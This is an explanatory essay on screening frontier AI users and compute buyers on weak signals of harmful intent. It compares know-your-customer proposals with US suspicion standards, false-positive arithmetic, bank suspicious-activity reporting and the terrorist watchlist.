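# Screening frontier AI users and compute buyers on weak individual signals

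## What screening on weak signals involves

Screening means checking people who want access to powerful AI systems for signs that they intend harm, and acting on those signs. AI companies, cloud providers and governments practise or propose it for two groups. The first group uses frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, through a chat window or a programming interface. The second buys large amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, often by renting it from a cloud provider. Nearly everyone in both groups is harmless, and the evidence about any one person is usually limited, such as a question about a toxin, an order that looks too large for the firm placing it, a nationality, or a selfie that does not match a passport. Each of these is a weak signal, a fact that raises the probability of harmful intent only slightly and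 usually has an innocent explanation.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes future models that could automate cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons. It also describes a gap in US export controls. At the time, a Chinese firm that could not legally buy an advanced AI chip could still rent time on one through the cloud. To address both problems, the paper proposes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice from banking in which a seller establishes who a customer is and judges the risk the customer poses.

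Mass violence was added to the list later, as a concern about chatbot users. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account over violent conversations. Lior (2026), in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, uses that case to ask whether AI companies should have a legal duty to warn. A firm that evades export controls leaves company records and payments for screeners to examine, whereas a lone attacker may leave only chat messages.

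### Three kinds of check

A seller can establish who a customer is, judge what the customer wants the access for, and monitor what the customer does with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling large-scale AI training, recommends that cloud providers do all three by verifying customers' identities, having them declare the purpose of each project, and logging usage under each customer's name.

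Establishing identity is mostly paperwork. Egan and Heim would have a compute provider collect a firm's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who really own or control it), then compare them with government registries. For a chatbot user, the equivalent may be a passport and a selfie. Chip exporters already do something similar, though *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes their checks as mostly collecting documents to confirm that the buyer is not a front for someone legally barred from buying. These checks work against people whose names are already on a list, but do little about someone with a clean record who has since formed a harmful plan. They also produce weak signals, since the paperwork shows details such as a customer's nationality and foreign ties.

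Judging a stated purpose means comparing the customer's story with the order. US guidance for exporters treats an order that does not fit the buyer's business as a red flag, such as a small trading company asking for thousands of AI chips. Beyond such obvious mismatches, there is little evidence to use. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can collect statements about planned use but will find them hard to verify. Cloud firms market privacy to customers, and some offer "confidential compute", which technically prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data. Customers can also lie, and an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that KYC in AI would "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

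Monitoring behaviour avoids relying on what users say about themselves, but behaviour is often ambiguous. The Cato essay imagines two users who type the same prompt to map the exposed services on a network, one to test a rural hospital system's defences and the other for a ransomware crew. Diab describes a similar problem with violent language in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, arguing that AI systems process enormous amounts of fictional, emotional and hypothetical violent language every day, and that companies lack the personal and psychological background that would show which threats are real. Research on a related problem, detecting suicide risk, gives some evidence of how software handles ambiguity. Pilot studies reviewed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* found that language models respond well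 when a user states an intention outright but inconsistently when the user is vague, and most weak signals are vague.

### Responses, from a refusal to a police report

What a false alarm costs depends on what the company or government does next. In rough order of severity, it can:

1. Refuse one request. The user can rephrase it, explain, or look elsewhere.
2. Switch the user to a weaker model, which some will barely notice and others will find useless for their work.
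3. Ask for identification. Anthropic began doing this to some users of its Claude models in April 2026, and according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*, an account may face restrictions or a ban if the user cannot complete the check.
4. Suspend the account.
5. Share the name, with competitors or with a government office. Egan and Heim propose both for compute buyers who fit a "high-risk" profile or try to evade the checks.
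6. Tell the police. A company's voluntary report of a user to the police is a referral.

The order is not strict. A start-up that depends on one cloud provider may suffer more from a suspension than from having its name quietly shared with the government and kept on file. But a suspended customer at least knows that something has happened and can complain, unlike one whose name was quietly shared.

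The last step has already happened in at least one case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a Claude user in Lee County, Florida, who wrote in September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. A message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring can pass such messages to human reviewers, who reported this one, and officers arrested the woman on a felony charge.

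Companies can also use a trusted access scheme, which refuses a capability to everyone by default and restores it to verified users. People who want something unusual then have to get verified, but nobody has to accuse them of anything.

### The ladder of suspicion standards

A suspicion standard is the strength of evidence someone must have before taking a given action against a person. Most of the vocabulary comes from US criminal procedure, whose central principle is that more intrusive actions require stronger evidence. Police Magazine's *Probable Cause and Reasonable Suspicion* uses *Terry v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court case on brief street stops, to explain that police need less justification for a stop than for an arrest because a stop infringes a person's liberty less.

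Some measures require no suspicion. A US bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even for a customer it has known for decades. Because the rule covers everyone, nobody has to justify singling out a particular customer.

Mere suspicion comes next. The treatise chapter *Reasonable Suspicion* notes that *Terry* condemned police action on an "inchoate and unparticularized suspicion or hunch". Justice Elena Kagan gave an example in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020, text on FindLaw), in which a deputy runs the number plate of a passing truck and learns that the state has suspended the owner's licence. States suspend licences over unpaid parking tickets and child support, so the suspension is little evidence of whether the owner would drive illegally. She suspected that stopping the truck on that basis would rest on little more than a hunch.

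Reasonable suspicion requires less evidence than probable cause, but an officer must still be able to state specific facts. In the real *Glover* case, unlike Kagan's, Kansas had revoked Charles Glover's licence, which it almost never does except for serious or repeated driving offences, so the owner had already shown a willingness to ignore the rules. The Court found that enough for a brief stop, and said the standard "falls considerably short" of 51 percent accuracy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only dissenter, objected that the stop rested on one key fact about the vehicle's owner, when suspicion should attach to the particular person. Her objection applies fairly well to AI screening, because a flag that fires on anyone who asks a certain kind of question also describes a category of people.

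An arrest or a search ordinarily requires probable cause. A police training article from the State of Indiana gives the example of a drunk driver. The officer sees erratic driving, smells alcohol, hears slurred speech and an admission of drinking, and watches the driver fail the sobriety tests. Any sensible person with those facts would conclude that the driver was drunk.

Imminent and credible risk is at the top of the ladder, though it measures something slightly different. It concerns how soon a serious harm may come and whether the threat is real, whereas probable cause can concern a tax fraud from five years ago. An example is someone who writes that he has bought a rifle and names the school he will attack tomorrow. US health privacy rules let a clinician disclose a patient's information to prevent a "serious and imminent" threat, and HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent”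 threat* states that the regulator will not second-guess a good-faith belief that one exists. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, as Lior recounts, the California Supreme Court went further and imposed a duty: a therapist with good reason to believe a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI adopted a version of the test for itself, and said that the Tumbler Ridge account had shown no "credible or imminent planning".

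### Whom the standards bind

Reasonable suspicion and probable cause bind governments. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing on AI (2026), the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires searches and seizures to be reasonable, which ordinarily means the government needs a warrant and probable cause. EFF, a digital rights group, says the government therefore needs a warrant describing what it is looking for before it can compel a company to hand over chat logs.

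The Fourth Amendment does not apply to private actors, so while that rule stands, nothing in the amendment prevents an AI company from searching its own users' conversations or suspending someone on a hunch. Gray (2024), in *The Fourth Amendment State Agency Requirement*, doubts that the rule is sound, citing Justice Samuel Alito's remark that some of the greatest threats to privacy may now come from powerful companies. The rule has an exception for a private party that acts as an instrument or agent of the government, which *Introduction to the Fourth Amendment* says depends on how far the government took part. This exception could matter a good deal if KYC becomes compulsory. The Cato Institute warns that broad mandates might "quietly deputize" AI labs, in which case the labs' searches might come under constitutional limits that do not apply to voluntary ones.

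Otherwise companies choose their own standards, and the wording varies. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Nvidia promises KYC screening for "users with high output needs", whether or not they are under suspicion. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has two standards for disclosure to the authorities. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower test for emergencies, which requires a danger of death or serious physical injury.

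That narrower formula comes from federal law. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers of electronic communication services to give customer data to the government, and *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) compares OpenAI's disclosure policy with the Act's emergency exception. A provider may disclose messages if it "in good faith, believes" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The standard was higher until 2002, when Congress removed a version that required the provider to "reasonably" believe in an "immediate" danger, according to the amendment notes at CounselStack. The current standard depends more on the provider's sincerity than on the quality of its evidence, and it permits but does not require a referral.

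### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 plan serious harm. The base rate, meaning the share of the screened population with harmful intent, is one in a million. The company runs a classifier, an automated system that sorts prompts, conversations or accounts into suspicious and not suspicious. It catches 90 percent of the users planning harm and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, and the 0.1 percent error rate is optimistic for such a vague target.

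The classifier flags 90 of the 100 planners. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,999,900 users, which comes to about 100,000 false positives, innocent people whom the screen picks out. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are what the screen looks for, and here it is 90 out of roughly 100,090, or 0.09 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Write *H* for harmful intent and *F* for a flag:

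$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(F \mid H)\,P(H) + P(F \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.000001}{0.9 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.0009$$

The flag is evidence, because a planner is 900 times as likely as an innocent user to set it off (0.9 divided by 0.001). But innocent users outnumber planners by a million to one, so about 1,100 innocent users set it off for every planner who does.

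Most people, including those whose work depends on it, find it hard to see that most positive results can be false when a condition is rare. In a 1978 experiment retold in Communications of the ACM, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely someone with a positive result was to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test had a false positive rate of 5 percent. The answer is about 2 percent, and only 18 percent of participants got it right. Counter-terrorism has produced more false alarms per real case than medicine. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a rough calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier that programmes searching phone records and social networks for terrorist plots produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat.

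The usual remedy is a second review. Suppose human reviewers examine all the flagged accounts, keep 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the innocent users flagged, and make their mistakes independently of the classifier's. That would leave 81 planners and about 1,000 innocent users, a precision of 7.5 percent, which is some 80 times that of the classifier alone. More than nine in ten of the users still flagged would be innocent, and 19 of the original 100 planners would have been missed. To get to even odds, the company would need another independent test that a planner was about twelve times as likely as an innocent user to fail.

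That calculation depends mostly on the reviewer's errors being independent of the classifier's, and in real reviews they seldom are. A reviewer who reads the same conversation sees the same violent sentence, lacks the same context, and knows that the classifier flagged it. The classifier has also already screened out the innocent cases that are easy to recognize. If reviewers keep 10 percent of the remaining innocent cases instead of 1 percent, about 10,000 remain and precision drops to 0.8 percent. New information helps. Bank staff who clear sanctions-list alerts, for example, start from a matching name and then compare dates of birth, which the name search may not have used. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) reports that almost all of these alerts are false. Information that overlaps with what the classifier already used adds less. *Comparing Conventional and Machine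 Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment*, a study of domestic abuse cases, found that once a model had two years of criminal history, answers to the standard risk questionnaire barely improved its predictions. The conventional predictions that the machine learning models were meant to improve on had been less accurate than guessing from the base rate alone.

There is no official answer to what level of suspicion 7.5 percent amounts to. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug dog's alert, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that probable cause is not reducible to "precise definition or quantification". According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the same holds for reasonable suspicion. Kagan's concurring opinion in *Glover* does provide a basis for a guess. She wrote that a low enough hit rate could itself negate an officer's reasonable suspicion, and gave an extreme example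 in which every car had ten drivers and losing a licence cut a person's driving by 90 percent. If the ten share the car equally, the chance that the unlicensed owner is driving is about 1 percent, and she would not have allowed the stop. By that standard, the classifier's flag is not enough on its own, but a flag that survives a truly independent review might justify a brief, mild measure. This comparison is only weak support, because Kagan was writing about cars and in a concurring opinion.

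Low precision does not condemn every response. Most fire alarms are false too, as Scientific American points out, and people put up with them because the inconvenience is small and the protection large. Refusing a single request to 100,000 innocent users costs each of them a few minutes. Sending 100,000 names to the police would swamp the police and frighten a great many people for nothing. (Whether the required probability should also fall as the possible harm rises is a separate and harder argument.)

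Precision also improves when the company screens a small group chosen for a relevant reason. Suppose it runs the same classifier only on the 10,000 customers who have asked for an especially dangerous capability, and 10 of the 100 planners are among them. It flags 9 planners and about 10 innocent customers, a precision of 47 percent, and staff can telephone all 19. The classifier is no better, but the base rate has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. Choosing 10,000 users at random would not raise it. The higher precision is much of the appeal of screening compute buyers above a high threshold, which Egan and Heim expected to affect only a few customers. Even the Cato Institute calls KYC sensible when a lab gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. In the example, however, the other 90 planners are never screened, because they have not asked for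 the capability.

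## Bank customer checks and suspicious-activity reports

US law requires banks to check everyone who opens an account, not just a small group chosen for a relevant reason, and to monitor the account afterwards. The main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has widened several times since. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the Act and stores the reports filed under it. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 335,000 filers, including casinos and money transmitters as well as banks. Know-your-customer (KYC) proposals for AI and cloud computing copy most of this system's steps.

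### From a new account to a report

A bank first establishes who the customer is by collecting and checking a name, date of birth, address and identifying number. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one person who runs it. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* distinguishes verifying an owner's identity from establishing that the person really owns the company. The bank may take the customer's word on ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it, so a front man with a genuine passport can pass.

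The bank then gives the customer a risk rating. It works out what the customer does and what payments to expect, and it asks customers it considers risky more questions. A shop that wires cash abroad will usually get a higher risk rating than a salaried teacher. Software then compares the customer's payments with that profile and with known laundering patterns, and staff review the alerts.

Banks can file two kinds of report. One is the currency transaction report, which is automatic for cash above $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that amount in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the adjusted amount would have been about $72,880 in 2023. A threshold that kept pace with prices would have eliminated at least 90 percent of these reports every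 year since 2014.

The suspicious-activity report depends on judgment. Congress authorized it in 1992, and it is the closer model for reporting an AI user.

### How much suspicion a bank needs

The federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must report one if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

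- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The last of these does not require the bank to suspect a particular crime. Suppose a retired teacher receives $40,000 from abroad and wires it to someone else the next day. The bank may have to report her. If she shows that the money came from selling a flat and was used to buy another, the bank has an explanation and can drop the matter.

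Because the three verbs are alternatives, the weakest, "has reason to suspect", is enough. It applies when the facts should have made the bank's staff suspicious, even if they weren't, so a bank cannot protect itself by failing to look.

US regulations do not define suspicion any further, but an English court has tried to. Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for "ghost workers", and the money went into her bank accounts. A jury convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds while "knowing or suspecting" that he was a criminal. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would do. In the 2006 appeal, *R v Da Silva*, Lord Justice Longmore said those words were liable to mislead. A person who suspects must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the facts exist, and a vague feeling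 of unease is not enough. But the court refused to require reasonable grounds for the suspicion, because Parliament had not written that requirement into the offence. It upheld her conviction.

Da Silva was a defendant, not a bank, but the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also uses the word "suspect" in its reporting duty for banks, with "reasonable grounds for suspecting" as an alternative. Longmore put no number on "more than fanciful", but it could plausibly mean a chance of a few percent, which is less than a US police officer would normally need to stop a car.

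The government faces a stricter test when it asks banks about a person. Under the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can ask banks across the country whether they hold accounts for a named person, but only if the investigators reasonably suspect, based on "credible evidence", that the person has engaged in terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025, concerning 6,883 subjects. Banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the same year.

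### What investigators get from the reports

In arguing against similar checks in AI, the Cato Institute cites a single year in which the system cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

FinCEN received about 28.7 million reports in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 21.5 million were currency reports, and the rest were suspicious-activity reports and some smaller categories. Only about one in six reports reflected anyone's suspicion.

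The cost is harder to check. A GAO review estimated direct compliance costs in 2018 for only 11 banks, which is too few to confirm or refute a national total. At those banks, verifying identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs on average, and reporting accounted for 28 percent. Dividing $59 billion by 28 million reports gives roughly $2,100 per report, but much of that money paid for things other than reporting.

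The 275 investigations are a poor measure of the benefit because they come from one agency and probably include only cases that a bank's report started. IRS figures for fiscal year 2025 show that a filing started 11.7 percent of the agency's criminal investigations, while almost 89 percent involved a main subject on whom some institution had filed a report. The FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to such reports that year, and courts convicted 2,795.

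Law enforcement's best argument for the reports is that they work as an index. A detective who already has a suspect can search the database for accounts, addresses and business partners without having to guess which bank to ask. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* describes an earlier GAO survey in which 59 percent of personnel at six federal agencies had used the data to start or assist criminal investigations.

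Some of the supporting numbers are weaker than they look. The IRS reports a 98 percent conviction rate in prosecution cases that involved a filing, but federal prosecutors win the great majority of their cases anyway. FinCEN's own survey found that 91 percent of users considered the data valuable, but response rates for the 2018–2022 editions ran from 2 to 10 percent, according to GAO, and people who find the database useless are probably less likely to respond. Being "tied to" a report also proves little about the report's value, because a drug dealer with a lot of cash will have currency reports on file whether or not anyone reads them.

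Most currency reports go unread. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023. Nearly all the agencies it surveyed still called the reports important, which is compatible with the low rate because nobody knows in advance which reports will matter.

The share of suspicious-activity reports that concern actual criminals is unknown. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which of their suspicions were right. In fiscal year 2025, subjects of investigation in five FBI programmes, which include complex financial crime and international terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports, or 0.4 percent of that year's total. This suggests that most reports lead to nothing soon, but it does not measure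 how many were right, because other agencies also use the reports and some will matter years later.

The monitoring software raises many more alerts than banks report. People in the industry often say that more than 90 percent are false alarms, in line with the research on sanctions-list alerts. Such figures generally count an alert as false when the bank's staff close it without filing a report, so they measure how often staff disagree with the software. They do not include launderers whom both the software and the staff missed.

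### Why banks report too much

Filing an unnecessary report takes a bank some staff time, but the rule protects it from liability to the customer for filing the report or keeping it secret. A bank may face large penalties if it misses a launderer. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties on only three institutions, including TD Bank.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *L* the bank's loss if regulators later punish it for not filing, and *p* the probability that they will. A bank that cares only about its own costs files whenever

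$$p \times L > c, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a report costs a bank $500 and missing a real case would cost it $5 million (both figures are made up), the bank saves money on average by filing whenever the chance that a case is real exceeds one in 10,000. The bank leaves the harm to innocent customers out of this calculation because it does not bear that harm. The result is defensive over-reporting, which higher penalties make worse.

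Currency reports provide the best direct evidence of defensive filing. Banks may exempt some low-risk business customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because exemptions take more time, cost more and carry more compliance risk than filing. So they keep reporting the takings of grocery stores and petrol stations. Banks have just as clear an incentive to file suspicious-activity reports defensively, but without data on which reports were useful, nobody can say how many are defensive.

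Examiners add to the pressure to file reports. They cited about 23 percent of supervised banks for Bank Secrecy Act violations each year in fiscal years 2015–2018, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Only a small percentage of those violations involved weaknesses in a bank's whole compliance programme, but a compliance officer who expects a citation about every four years has good reason to file when in doubt.

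Over-reporting burdens the police as well. In 1994, Congress ordered the Treasury to cut the number of currency reports by at least 30 percent. In 2001, according to the Cato Institute, Congress found that the volume of these reports was "once again interfering with effective law enforcement".

### Deposits just under the line

People can avoid a fixed reporting threshold by splitting up their transactions, which is called structuring. Someone with $18,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, and neither deposit triggers a currency report. In 1987 the Treasury responded by making banks add up a person's cash transactions over a business day. This stops someone who visits three branches in an afternoon, but not someone who spreads the deposits over several days. Congress made structuring a federal crime, even when the money is legal, and banks must file a suspicious-activity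 report if they suspect a customer of it.

As a result, a cash deposit just under the $10,000 reporting threshold has become a weak signal of laundering. A restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 the morning after a busy night looks much like a launderer. The bank can ask where the cash came from, but a launderer can also say it came from a restaurant.

Lowering the reporting threshold brings in more ordinary transactions, and people can still keep theirs below the new limit. Since early 2025 FinCEN has ordered money-service businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges, to report much smaller cash transactions in parts of the south-western border region. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes the current version, which runs from September 2026 to March 2027 and covers cash transactions from $1,000 upwards in selected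 postcodes in Texas and New Mexico. That threshold is low enough to catch a lot of people cashing their wages. FinCEN also encourages businesses there to report transactions that look designed to stay below $1,000.

### What happens to the customer

The eCFR text forbids a bank and its staff to disclose a suspicious-activity report or anything that would reveal one, so the customer never hears about it from the bank. If someone subpoenas the report for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse. Government officials may not disclose it either, except as their official duties require. The secrecy is needed because a launderer who knew of a report would move the money. But an innocent customer cannot correct a mistake she does not know about, and the system gives her no way to appeal.

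The customer may notice that the bank has closed her account. An ordinary account earns a bank little, so closing one that looks risky is often the cheapest response, especially if the account keeps generating alerts. Banks call this de-risking, and customers who lose their accounts call it debanking.

Good numbers are scarce. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints about the nine largest. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the agency's October 2026 report, which found that all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that could affect a customer's access on the basis of political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. Some relied on "reputation risk" without clear standards. These findings about policies do not establish how many people lost accounts,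 or how many of those lost them because of a suspicious-activity report.

Banks had also been saying less than the law allowed. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued the *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* after banks and others complained that they did not know what they could tell customers. The ban on disclosure covers the report but not the facts behind it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) lists what a bank may now safely do, such as asking where money came from or explaining that it closed an account over suspected fraud. Under the statement, as quoted in American Banker's *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*, this does not count as disclosing a report, even though the customer may well guess that one exists. The statement helps customers whose banks choose to talk to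 them, but it does not oblige any bank to give reasons.

### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The government can collect all this without a warrant largely because of *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an unlicensed whiskey still in Georgia. They subpoenaed his cheques and statements from two banks, which did not tell him. Miller argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, but the Supreme Court held that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller, by voluntarily giving them the information, had taken the risk that they would pass it on.

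Congress responded in 1978 with a statute that gives customers some notice and some chance to object when federal agencies want their records. The statute exempts reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. The House Judiciary Committee's interim staff report, *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), complains that federal law enforcement gets financial data "often without legal process".

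The Court has since limited this reasoning. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though the phone company holds them, but it left *Miller* in force for bank records. EFF's view that the government needs a warrant for chat logs depends on courts treating chatbot conversations as more like location records or private letters than like cheques.

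### Changes proposed in 2026

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would weaken the incentive to over-report. It would let institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, institutions with an established programme would not face significant supervisory action unless they had significant or systemic failures. That would lower *p* in the formula above for a single missed case. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* explains that regulators would also give credit for effective use of AI in monitoring. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version.

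Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the department was also working on higher reporting thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known a customer. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that the Treasury's study of the thresholds was by then five years overdue. Considering the length of the relationship makes sense, because years of ordinary payments are evidence about a person. It would not help new customers or recent immigrants, whose history a bank cannot see.

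A FinCEN proposal of November 17, 2026 would drop the requirement to recheck a company's owners each time the company opens another account, relief that FinCEN had already granted in February. But it would also add a signal by stating expressly that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that banks would not have to ask in every case, and warns that they may struggle to decide how to react to the answer. A bank worried about penalties would find it easiest to turn the customer away.

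## The US terrorist watchlist and the No Fly List

Unlike a suspicious-activity report, a place on the US terrorist watchlist can by itself restrict a person. The most severe restriction bars a person from every flight to, from or within the United States, even if no prosecutor has ever charged them with a crime. The FBI has maintained the list since 2003, through an office now called the Threat Screening Center, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 exposed how little US agencies had shared with each other about suspects. The list holds names, dates of birth, photographs and fingerprints. Some proposals would have cloud providers check compute buyers against lists like this one.

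### How a name gets onto the list

Good Morning America's *How 'the Terrorist Watch List' Works* explains that the first tip may come from a federal agent, an ordinary citizen or a social media post. An intelligence or law enforcement agency then nominates the person. If the suspicion concerns international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which keeps a larger classified database and forwards the names that seem to qualify. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision, and no judge takes part.

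The screening center rejects very few nominations. In a 2014 court filing, the government said that agencies made 468,749 nominations in fiscal year 2013 and that the center rejected 4,915, or about 1 percent. The low rate could mean that agencies prepare their cases well or that the center checks them lightly.

The standard for nominating someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion, and the National Counterterrorism Center's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013) has a chapter on how to apply it. The nominating official needs specific information suggesting that the person is a known or suspected terrorist, and, as with a police stop, a hunch is not enough. But the standard requires neither "concrete facts" nor "irrefutable evidence", as Scahill and Devereaux (2014) pointed out in *The Secret Government Rulebook For Labeling You a Terrorist* when they published the leaked document.

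The government uses the standard for a brief police stop to justify a watchlist restriction that has no end date. An officer who stops a driver soon has to find more evidence or let the driver go, and may have to defend the stop in court. A watchlist entry can last for years, and the person usually never learns of it.

Some people are listed on less than that, because the guidance has exceptions for close relatives and associates of suspected terrorists, mainly to help immigration officers. The ACLU's *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013) objects that the association "may be wholly innocent".

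### What listing does

GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes the parts of the list and how each can affect US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents).

| Part of the list | Who qualifies | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus one of the threats described below | No flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Extra airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
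| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Much the same as the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or of entry |
| Exceptions | A link to a suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion | Loss of fast-track airport screening, closer immigration checks |

To put someone on the No Fly List, the government must also believe that the person poses a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad. A threat of violent terrorism anywhere also qualifies if the person is capable of carrying it out. This test is closer to the strictest standards of suspicion because it concerns what someone may do and not only whom they know, although the attack need not be imminent.

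Agencies also consult the watchlist outside airports, when they issue passports, grant security clearances and run background checks on gun buyers, although a listing does not automatically disqualify anyone. A police officer who checks a listed driver's details gets an instruction to approach with caution and call the screening center. The FBI tells officers not to mention the list to the driver.

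### The loosening after December 2009

In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the US embassy in Abuja that he feared his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported the warning, and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) entered the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, in its classified database, but its analysts did not think the information met the standard for the watchlist. On Christmas Day Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with nearly 300 people on board. The bomb failed to explode properly, and other passengers overpowered him.

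The White House review of January 2010 mostly blamed poor analysis. The government already had other intelligence about a plot in Yemen involving a Nigerian, but nobody had connected it to the father's warning. In May, the Senate Intelligence Committee also faulted the listing standard and analysts' strict reading of it.

The government issued new guidance that July, which still called the standard reasonable suspicion but gave more weight to a single tip. Officials told the Washington Post in December 2010 that one tip could be enough to list someone if they judged it credible. According to Scahill and Devereaux, the 2013 guidance tells agencies not to automatically discount single-source information, whether it comes from a letter, a social media post or someone who walks into an embassy. Agencies should weigh the source's credibility and how specific the information is, and then nominate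 "even if that source is uncorroborated". A respected banker's warning about his own son would probably be enough under that rule.

The reform's main weakness is that the father's warning would probably have been enough under the old rule too, if someone had combined it with the intelligence from Yemen. Better analysis would have picked out this young man, whereas a lower bar also picks out other sons whose fathers are worried about them, and hardly any of those sons are bombers. In the reform's defence, agencies can change a rule much faster than they can learn to connect scattered reports, and the next warning might arrive with no other intelligence to connect it to. OpenAI similarly loosened its rule for police referrals in 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge killings.

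The No Fly criteria also widened. The Associated Press reported in February 2012 that a person no longer had to threaten aviation to be put on the list. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) found that agencies were submitting more information than before the attempted attack and were worried about how to process it all.

### How large the lists are, and how often they are wrong

The main watchlist held about 440,000 people at the end of 2010, according to the Washington Post. Leaked documents put it at 680,000 in mid-2013, and the government told a court that it had reached about 1.2 million by June 2017. The No Fly List grew faster, from roughly 10,000 people in early 2011 to 21,000 a year later and 81,000 in 2016. Nearly all of them are foreigners. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, put the main watchlist at more than a million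 people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

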